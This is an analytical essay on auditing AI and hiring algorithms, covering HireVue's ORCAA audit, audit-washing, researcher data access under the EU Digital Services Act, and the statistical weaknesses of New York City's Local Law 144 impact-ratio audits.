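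They also want limited legal protection for auditors who follow professional rules. An auditor who sold a company's data to a competitor, or failed to keep it secure, could lose her credentials. Journalists, law firms and campaign groups should be able to qualify as well as academics, because academics tend to study what is new enough to publish.

Three national institutions would support this work. The public would report harm to an incident database, as American doctors and patients report the side effects of drugs, and regulators would use the reports to decide what needs an audit. An oversight board would vet auditors and set standards. A register would hold a report of every audit and release at least a summary, either to everyone or to people who apply. A company like HireVue could then no longer use a non-disclosure agreement to control what the public learned about its audit.

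The register is the most convincing of these proposals because it would work for commissioned audits as well as adversarial ones. The incident database may miss harm in poor neighbourhoods, where people complain less about bad streets than people elsewhere and may also complain less about bad algorithms. The oversight board is harder to reconcile with independent auditing. If it decides who may audit and how widely, outsiders gain access to data but lose some of their freedom to choose what to investigate. Legislators could limit this loss by requiring credentials only for confidential data and letting anyone test a product from outside.

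### What researchers can see now

Researchers have lost some of their easiest access to platform data. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), X, then called Twitter, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. Both companies had offered these services voluntarily, so they could withdraw them.

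Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million people in the EU each month must give outsiders access. A company that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services.

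The European Commission (2025) describes two ways for researchers to get platform data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections, fundamental rights and children. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can apply directly to the company for data that is already public on its platform. "Vetted researchers" can get data that is not public. They must first consider whether public data would be enough, according to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They then apply to a national authority, which checks the request and passes it to the company.

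The second route has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. On 19 February 2026 it learned that it had failed on five of seven points, including proof that its members qualified as vetted researchers and were independent of commercial interests. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) reports that two of the members had helped test the procedure in a pilot, so applicants without that experience might have found it even harder. A Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and nobody had yet obtained any data. The Commission had met the platforms the day before to help launch the first requests.

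Even when the Act works, it will not help someone examine a typical hiring tool, because few such tools have close to 45 million users. That person would have to use one of the five designs from 2014.

### An audit of AI agents in 2026

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in everyday decisions, which most audits and laws do not cover. They studied agents, AI systems that act on a person's behalf, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For each group they compared, a language model invented 20 characters with names, backgrounds and preferences. The agents played these characters and chose between two reasonable actions, such as reserving a childcare place through an online portal or by texting the provider. If the share choosing the portal differed significantly between groups, the auditors recorded a case of bias.

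They tried 804 combinations of an everyday activity with race, gender identity or political ideology, and ended up with 506 cases. Some patterns recurred. For example, in 20 cases with a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.

The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for it. If a scenario showed no significant difference, they could replace it up to three times. If the model treated every group alike, their test would still find a significant difference about one time in twenty, so with four attempts each, up to 150 or so of the 804 combinations could have shown one by chance. Chance can't account for all 506 cases, but it may account for many of them.

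The second half of the audit tested the idea that the public should help choose the questions. The auditors showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which deserved review first. In 8,010 choices, people favoured cases with high stakes or wide relevance, and cases in which every character from a group had acted alike. The size of the gap mattered less. But people may overlook a stereotype because they share it. When female characters were quicker than male ones to sound a siren at a stranger, one participant objected that the agents made women look too fearful, while another found their behaviour realistic.

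One of the five authors works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. Like Gebru's job in 2018, this shows that few people who can audit AI are independent of the companies that make it, but it does not discredit the findings.

### Closed systems, lawsuits and updates

Critics point out that outsiders cannot see a system's internals, so they can often show that its results are unequal but not why. Supporters reply that the person whom a system misjudges suffers either way, and that the company can look for the cause once it knows of the problem. This reply is reasonable for products that the public can try, leaving aside how much anyone can infer from outputs alone. It fails for systems that outsiders cannot reach, such as the agents that OpenAI was running internally in July 2026, which no journalist with test accounts could have examined. To audit such systems,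 someone needs a right of access under a contract or a law.

Legal risk is harder to dismiss, because it undermines the main advantage of outside audits. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may choose her question based on which companies are least likely to sue. Recruiting human testers lowers the risk. The protection that Raji, Xu and colleagues propose would lower it further, but only if legislators adopt it.

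Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later work also called *Auditing Algorithms*, describe the content that algorithms select as constantly changing and short-lived. A company can change its product the day after an audit is published and truthfully say that the findings are out of date. Sometimes the auditor wanted that change, as with the face services in 2018. At other times the company only says that it has changed, and outsiders can check this without asking permission. Repeated audits found that Facebook's advertising system still discriminated against minority users in job and housing advertisements after the company had said it would stop.

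Repeated audits need funding, and a newspaper that has published its story has little reason to run the same test again a year later. The "algorithm observatory" that Sandvig and colleagues proposed would fill this gap by auditing platforms routinely in the public interest.

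## The case that audits can protect companies instead of checking them

Some critics think that an audit can leave a company under less scrutiny than before instead of making it behave better, because customers, regulators and judges may stop asking questions about a system once they hear that somebody has checked it. Supporters of audits disagree about who should do them and what the criteria should be, but all of them expect good audits to improve companies' behavior.

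### Trust that a weak audit has not earned

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu describe the danger of audit-washing in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). A company audit-washes when it presents an audit as proof that its system is fair or lawful, although the auditor established much less. The practice resembles greenwashing, in which a company takes cosmetic steps and claims credit for protecting the environment. A weak audit can be worse than none because people may trust the system more than if nobody had audited it.

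Goodman and Tréhu want agreed answers to four questions. Who conducts the audit, and how independent and qualified are they? Does the auditor examine only the code, or also the people and business around it? Why is the audit done, for instance to check compliance with one law or with a broad ethical goal? Which methods and standards does the auditor use? If these questions stay open, a company can pick the answers that suit it, and outsiders cannot compare its audit with anyone else's.

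The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, often makes companies that have violated people's privacy hire an outside assessor. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessors check a company against its own goals, so their conclusions can be accurate and still mislead anyone who takes them as proof of good privacy practice.

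Goodman and Tréhu's other main example is weaker. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that harshly criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and election misinformation. The report produced hostile headlines, so it is unlikely to have given Facebook much unearned trust. The audit had no agreed standard for passing, but the problem was that Facebook did not have to act on the report, and it said it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

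### The HireVue audit

HireVue's audit, which Farley and Lansang used to argue for compulsory standards, better supports the claim that audits can protect companies. The company's software records job applicants answering set questions on camera and can score their answers. In 2019, a campaign group complained to the FTC that HireVue judged people with a secret algorithm and falsely denied using facial recognition, according to EPIC's *In re HireVue*.

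HireVue then hired ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's audit firm. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company had hired the firm to examine different stakeholders' concerns. The audit took place in April and May 2020 and covered ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software used recorded answers and games to rate each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

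ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked how the tool could fail and what that would mean for each of those interviewed. HireVue then listed the steps it would take. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

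ORCAA also said that its work was not a comprehensive audit and left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict performance in a particular client's jobs. It described the case it examined as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA took the company's word that it had made the promised improvements.

In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". Zuloaga (2021) also called it representative in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog.

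Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution think tank, became the audit's best-known critic. The table lists objections from him and others, along with HireVue's replies. Some of the objections appeared in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. HireVue replied in comments to VentureBeat and in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

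| Objection | HireVue's reply |
|---|---|
| ORCAA examined one assessment, and not the type most likely to be biased. | ORCAA asked for a single case, and the one chosen overlaps substantially with what most candidates take. |
| ORCAA did not analyse the data or test the models. | HireVue did not limit access. ORCAA's approach focused on how the tool affects people. |
| HireVue misrepresented the audit to get good publicity. | The chief executive denied this. The press release named the specific use that ORCAA had audited. |
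| Readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the report. | HireVue had made the report publicly available. |

O'Neil said she could not comment. Her colleague Jacob Appel told VentureBeat that if people disliked how HireVue had released the results, the lack of legal standards for audits was partly to blame.

HireVue's replies about scope and access are plausible. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged the company to choose a "challenging" case because hard cases teach more, so the narrow scope does not show that HireVue was hiding anything. The reply about publicity is much less convincing, because HireVue told the public that the case was representative when its auditor had written that it might not be. Accounts also differ on how public the report was. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) said readers could download it from HireVue's website,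 but Goodman and Tréhu wrote later that year that downloading it still required signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Better audits would answer most of these complaints. Engler contrasts ORCAA's work with Northeastern University researchers' audit of Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software. The researchers examined data and source code, chose some of the seven models at random and kept the right to publish. Some later commercial reports state their limits clearly. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), written for the hiring company Harver, has separate headings for independence, scope and what was out of scope.

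But ORCAA stated the limits of its audit on the first two pages, and HireVue still called the case representative. The rules therefore also have to bind the company that quotes the audit, as the rules on certification marks already do. The charge of audit-washing would not apply to a thorough audit that the company summarized honestly, so it is a reason to improve audits rather than abandon them.

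### Organisations that learn to be auditable

In the 1990s Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and public services. In *The Audit Society*, he argues that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver. Auditors need something they can check, so organisations create records and numerical targets. Staff then work to produce the right records, which can gradually stop reflecting the activity they describe.

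A summary of Power's research for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, gives an example. Value-for-money audits promised to find out whether public policies worked, but in practice auditors tended to look at cost and at whatever outputs they could measure. (The REF is itself a kind of audit, for which universities must document the influence of their research.)

AI companies could drift in the same way. In Goodman and Tréhu's 2022 reading, the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to verify that a large platform has assessed its risks and that its remedies fit its own findings, but does not require them to assess the risks themselves. A platform could therefore overlook a serious risk and still pass its audit.

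ORCAA's audit of HireVue led to an improvement in one measure without showing whether candidates were better off. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap. But ORCAA did not report whether these candidates then scored higher or lower than they had with human reviewers.

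Better audits would answer only part of Power's argument. An auditor who studies hiring results instead of documents leaves less room for drift, but she still needs a measure, and companies can learn to satisfy that too. If a tool passes with an impact ratio of 0.8, a developer may adjust it to reach 0.81 and then stop. Even a perfect auditor would face this problem, because it comes from how people prepare for audits. She could reduce it by changing her tests and not announcing them in advance.

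Power's evidence comes mainly from other fields, so it is uncertain how much drift to expect at AI companies. Preparing for an audit can also start useful discussions, as it did at AstraZeneca. Power himself wrote in The Independent in 1994 that demanding audits were often necessary, and that he objected to a narrow idea of audit that displaced other kinds of accountability. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them.

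### Whether the system should exist at all

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2023 that even well-run audits can serve the industry. It said that audits entrench large companies, burden the people with the fewest resources, and draw attention away from stronger measures.

An audit requirement tells a company to inspect and document its system. A large company can treat this as a routine expense, but it would find a firm limit on what the system may do harder to accommodate. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have also published their own audit tools, which helps them influence what counts as an audit. AI Now notes that a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that binding rules were premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks.

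The second complaint is that reformers expect people with little money to find faults in the products of very rich companies. Reformers often propose that affected communities take part in audits, or that researchers get access to platforms' data. The slow start of data access under the Digital Services Act supports this complaint. Governments could address much of it by paying for the work, and could exempt small companies from audits they cannot afford, as Illinois does. Large companies would still have influence over audit methods.

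The third complaint would apply even to a perfect audit. AI Now quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" Even if an auditor proved that a tool reads faces equally well for every group of applicants, people could still object to employers judging anyone by their face.

HireVue gave up facial analysis after bad publicity and internal research, and began removing it before ORCAA started work, so the audit was not the reason. Zuloaga told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data usually contributed only about 0.25% of a model's predictive power. But in 2019, VentureBeat reported, a HireVue executive had said that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. The software may therefore have raised or lowered people's scores for something that barely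 improved its predictions.

An auditor can get closer to answering this question than ORCAA did. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those from trained reviewers or psychometric tests, but not whether high scorers turned out to be good at the job. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, propose an audit of the assumptions that justify using a hiring tool. An auditor could use it to conclude that a tool has no sound basis. But if the tool works, no auditor can decide for the public whether employers should be allowed to use it, because that is a political decision.

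AI Now's claim that audits crowd out stronger measures is harder to establish. AI Now shows that companies prefer procedures to prohibitions, but not that legislators would have passed prohibitions if nobody had offered them audits. The EU's AI Act uses both prohibitions and audits, banning most systems that infer people's emotions at work and requiring conformity assessments for other hiring tools.

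### A limited check or none

Defenders of audits reply that a limited check can still expose faults. The HireVue audit led the company to discover that answers from different ethnic groups were sent to a human reviewer at different rates. It also made public that HireVue had not yet studied whether regional accents affected scores. Even Engler grants that the audit created slightly more transparency than a private review would have. He compares it with the case of Amazon, which found that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling anyone. The public learned of the bias a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

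Kahn adds that the alternative to hiring software is human judgement, which is often arbitrary. Engler cites a review of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. This is a good reason to consider software, but it does little to defend a weak audit. To support Kahn's point, an auditor would have to show that the tool treats applicants better than recruiters do, and ORCAA did not compare the tool's hiring decisions with those of recruiters.

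The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that the alternative is often no check. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turned her down because their lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they could not fix. Ignorance protects such a company better than an audit would. She also said in AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions* that the makers of the most destructive algorithms "would never hire me". In a 2026 interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she said that her private clients, who usually came to her because they feared regulators or lawsuits, had disappeared after President Trump's re-election.

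A limited audit is therefore worth having at a company that would otherwise let nobody examine its systems, provided the company describes the audit honestly. This defence of limited audits is weaker when legislators are deciding what to require. They could demand a thorough audit or ban the practice, and a company can use a favourable report from a limited audit to argue that neither is necessary.

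## Whether the criteria measure what matters: New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires the kind of audit that supporters of fixed criteria recommend. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has calculated specified figures for the tool within the past year. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, so the law is a good test of whether criteria precise enough to check also detect the discrimination they are meant to find.

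### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use AI or similar statistical methods to make, or substantially assist with, hiring and promotion decisions. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that early screening counts as a decision but searching for people who have not applied does not. The law applies only if the job is based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or is remote but attached to an office there. The employer or employment agency is responsible for complying, even if a vendor built the tool and arranged the audit.

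Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no pass mark and does not require employers to act on the results, although they must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the tool moves forward or puts in a given class. If the tool gives scores, she calculates each group's scoring rate. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) quotes the rules' definition of this rate as the share of the group with a score "above the sample's median score". She then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

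The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The groups come from a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An audit with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups therefore produces 23 impact ratios, none of which covers age, disability or pregnancy.

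If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. New York did not adopt the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978 and under which agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure harms a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

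The rule of thumb is now losing its federal support. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable even for unintended unequal results. The EEOC planned to repeal its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York's auditors can still calculate ratios without the guidelines, but the EEOC also plans to change the workforce form, according to the law firm Seyfarth. If the EEOC removed some groups from the form, the city's auditors might no longer have to compare them.

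### Sampling error

An impact ratio of 0.8 looks exact, but it comes from one set of applicants, and another set would have given a different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a ratio of two rates, the usual method works with the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error is

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

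where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. With 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men selected, this is √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50), or about 0.16. Multiplying by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 1.36. Dividing and multiplying 0.8 by that factor gives an interval from about 0.59 to 1.09.

The audit is therefore consistent with a tool that selects women at little more than half the men's rate, and also with one that slightly favours women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between about 0.73 and 0.88. This is good evidence that the tool selects men and women at different rates, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

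Chance can also produce a low ratio where there is no bias. If a tool selected half of all men and half of all women in the long run, an audit of 100 people of each sex would still show a ratio of 0.8 or lower for one sex about 12% of the time. An auditor who calculates 23 ratios is more likely to find at least one that is low by chance. She also compares every group with whichever group did best, and a small group may have done best by luck.

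The rules do not require auditors to report confidence intervals. They let an auditor use invented test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not set a standard for what counts as one. The phrase is also odd, because statistical significance applies to a difference between groups, not to an audit.

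The city's own examples show how little the rules account for sample size. In one, from *The Rules of the City of New York*, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and one group contains four women. Two score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If a third had, the ratio would have been 1.00.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, however many people that is. The four women in the city's example are about 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must report their ratio. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 people, although it would be quite reliable. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish this exception because it mostly affects small groups, such as Native Americans and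 Pacific Islanders. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells audits under the law. Readers can still work out a missing ratio from the group's size and rate, which the summary must include, and this reduces the harm. Even so, a minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share.

### Missing data

A larger sample does not help if the applicants' sex or race is unknown. Many people decline to give this information, and some employers never ask for it. New York's auditors must count these applicants but leave them out of the ratios.

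Suppose the hiring tool also assessed 50 people whose sex is unknown. All of them could be women, and the tool could have rejected or selected all of them. The women's selection rate would then lie between 40/150, or 27%, and 90/150, or 60%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.2. (At the top of this range, women would be the group selected most often, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.83.)

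Unlike a 95% interval, this range reflects what the missing records could contain rather than chance, so it would stay just as wide with ten times as many applicants and ten times as many unknowns. The two kinds of uncertainty add together.

An auditor could narrow the range by checking the employer's records for how many of the 50 people the tool selected. If it selected 20, at worst the 30 it rejected were all women and the 20 it selected were all men. With the men's rate still fixed at 50% for simplicity, the women's ratio would be between 0.62 and 1.0. The city does not require auditors to report how the tool treated people of unknown sex or race, so readers usually cannot do this calculation.

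The effect can be large even when few records are missing. In the city's other worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. It also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were rejected Black applicants, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

The city forbids auditors to infer missing demographic data, for example by guessing race from names. The ICO's findings on recruitment tools that guess such traits support this ban. But it leaves auditors dependent on what applicants choose to disclose, and the published ratio doesn't show how many did.

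### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. Two of the six researchers worked at the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, and the others worked at universities.

The city keeps no public register of audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites, and used each audit they found to look for others by the same firm. Some companies had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies. They dropped one report because it disappeared before they could check it.

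The team ended up with 44 reports. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and the team counted each combination as a separate audit, for a total of 116. Eleven firms conducted the audits. Few employers publish audits, and those with bad results have a reason not to, so the published results may be better than those of hiring tools in general.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The tools may disadvantage some racial groups more than they disadvantage women, but chance would produce the same pattern, because there are more racial groups than sexes and many of them are small. When the team treated the results for sex, for race and for the combinations as separate sets, only 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those sets, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white one by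 enough to break the four-fifths rule, while the rest showed no clear trend.

An earlier study of 13 reports, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, sounds much more reassuring because 96% of its ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, so a vendor and a critic could each truthfully quote the one that suits them. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, an audit with 23 ratios would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

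Missing data were the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated a range for each ratio, using the method from the example of the 50 people above. If a group had *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* other applicants' race or sex was unknown, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). They divided both ends of this range by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

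The lower end of the range was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios, but the actual ratios may have been higher. A ratio would reach the lower end only if every unknown applicant belonged to one group and the tool rejected them all, which the researchers agree is unlikely. For the smallest groups, even a few unknown applicants make almost any ratio possible.

They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants belonged to the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would then be women, and the ratio would be between 0.64 and 1.04. The share of published ratios that could be below 0.8 fell from 70% to 28%. The researchers doubt that people who withhold their race resemble those who state it, so 28% may be too low. Under either assumption, the audits do not establish whether many of the tools would meet the four-fifths rule.

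The audits also suffered from simpler faults:

- For 86% of the audits, the team could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.
- In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, although the city's definition makes that impossible. Most of these came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes meant that it did not compare the groups with the one selected most often.
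- Two tools, audited in both years, looked for signs of cheating in HackerRank's tests for job applicants. Being "selected" by them was bad news, so the group that came under suspicion most often would have had the best possible ratio. The researchers left these tools out of their analysis of the ratios.

Auditors could therefore disagree even over a formula as simple as one rate divided by another. But because the city had set the formula, outsiders could see where auditors had departed from it.

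### Invented applicants and repeated results

About 16% of the reports used test data, which the city defines only as data not drawn from real use of the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set no requirements for such data so that good practice could develop. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so an audit based on them shows nothing about the tool. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

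Audits based on real data had problems too. An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the result if it contributed some of the records or is using the tool for the first time. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

The researchers noticed that reports on HireVue's tools published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include figures from the same analyses, without explanation. This may be legal, since the city allows employers to share data. But someone applying to JetBlue would reasonably expect the figures on its website to describe how JetBlue treats applicants.

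Some companies claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another tool's dashboard marked every result green based only on test data.

Gerchick and colleagues report that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even in audits where the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown, citing BABL AI's audits of a tool made by Eightfold. They found no published BABL AI audit in which a tool had failed, though companies may have withheld failed audits. Because a tool can pass with so much data missing, readers need to see the missing data next to the verdict, even when the auditor follows a method as detailed as the criterion audit.

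### Averages that hide individual jobs

Combining data can hide discrimination entirely. Sarah Bana, an economist who has studied hiring software, gives an example in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). A tool might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The table illustrates her example with invented numbers.

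| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 (white applicants) |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

An auditor who saw only the last row would find no difference between Black and white applicants, but a Black applicant for the finance job had half the chance of a white applicant.

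Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this problem in real data. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants played online games from the vendor Pymetrics, whose software then either recommended them or did not. Across all applications, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio for every other racial group was also above 0.8.

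The researchers then calculated the ratios for each position separately. They counted a position as harming a group only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. By this standard, 10.6% of positions harmed Black applicants and 5.3% harmed Asian applicants. Because some of these positions were popular, they received about 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people.

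The Northeastern University researchers audited seven of Pymetrics' models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid unequal selection rates. The later findings show that a good result before a tool goes into use is a poor substitute for checking its results in use. They don't contradict the audit, since seven models are a small sample and real applicants may differ from the people in the training data.

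The study covers only one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés, and the race of about 60% of applicants was unknown. Neither limit weakens the main point, that combined results for many jobs can look fair when the results for some of those jobs do not. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately, and note that auditors who follow the city's own example would apparently combine all positions.

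Separate reports are less precise, however, because each position has fewer applicants. If an employer selected 10 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women for one job, the ratio would again be 0.8, but the 95% interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6. Positions in the Pymetrics data averaged about 2,400 applications each, so large employers could report many of their jobs separately. A small company could not learn much from its own figures, but it would do better to combine several years of hiring for the same job than to use other employers' data on different jobs.

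### The trouble with the median

For tools that score applicants, the city counts how many people in each group score above the median, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this single cut-off cannot show whether a tool is biased among the highest scorers, from whom employers usually choose.

Imagine that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. More of the men score very high or very low, and more of the women score in between. Half of each sex scores above the median, but the ratio of men to women accepted depends on how many people the employer accepts.

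| Applicants the employer accepts | Men accepted | Women accepted | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.33 (women) |
| Top 100 (the city's measure) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Top 160 | 70 | 90 | 0.78 (men) |

The city's measure shows no disparity between men and women, but if the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's. If the employer interviews 160, men have the lower chance. The city's first draft of the rules compared average scores, which would not have revealed the problem either, because two groups can have the same average but very different spreads.

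To see whether this happens in practice, Filippi and colleagues studied a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and accepted those who scored at least 50 out of 100. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In three of them, some group's ratio was above 0.8 at the median but below 0.8 at the company's real cut-off. In a fourth, the reverse was true. In the clearest case, the ratio for candidates of two or more races was 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off.

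This evidence is modest because the two measures agreed in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and in one of the three hidden cases the two figures were 0.80 and 0.79. But the company's cut-off was also near the middle, and the measures might differ more at an employer that interviews only its top few candidates.

Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, suggest two replacements. One is the average of the impact ratio over every possible cut-off. The other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The first would not have flagged a problem for candidates of two or more races, since their average was 0.83, but the second would have, since their ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. When the auditor knows the employer's cut-off, the simplest solution is to calculate the ratio there, which the researchers agree is better. This is harder with data from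 several employers, which may all use different cut-offs, but the auditor could report the ratio at several points, such as the top 10%, 25% and 50%.

### Harms that no impact ratio shows

Even with better statistics, an employer would not know whether a tool works. A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would be useless. One commenter on the draft rules, in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias and ignores whether the scores are valid, meaning whether they measure what the job needs. Selection rates can differ because the applicants' relevant skills differ, even when the tool is fair. Equal rates can also come from an unfair tool that makes different kinds of mistakes about different groups.

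The ratio also covers only the tool's output. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that it shows who received a high ranking but not who got the job. If recruiters ignore highly ranked applicants from one group, the tool's figures will not change.

Other harms occur before an applicant is selected or rejected. Some employers now use AI agents that can ask applicants for more information, and an agent might demand extra evidence from one group more often than from another. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, measures this difference and notes that current audits of hiring tools do not. Both groups could have the same selection rate even though one had to do more work.

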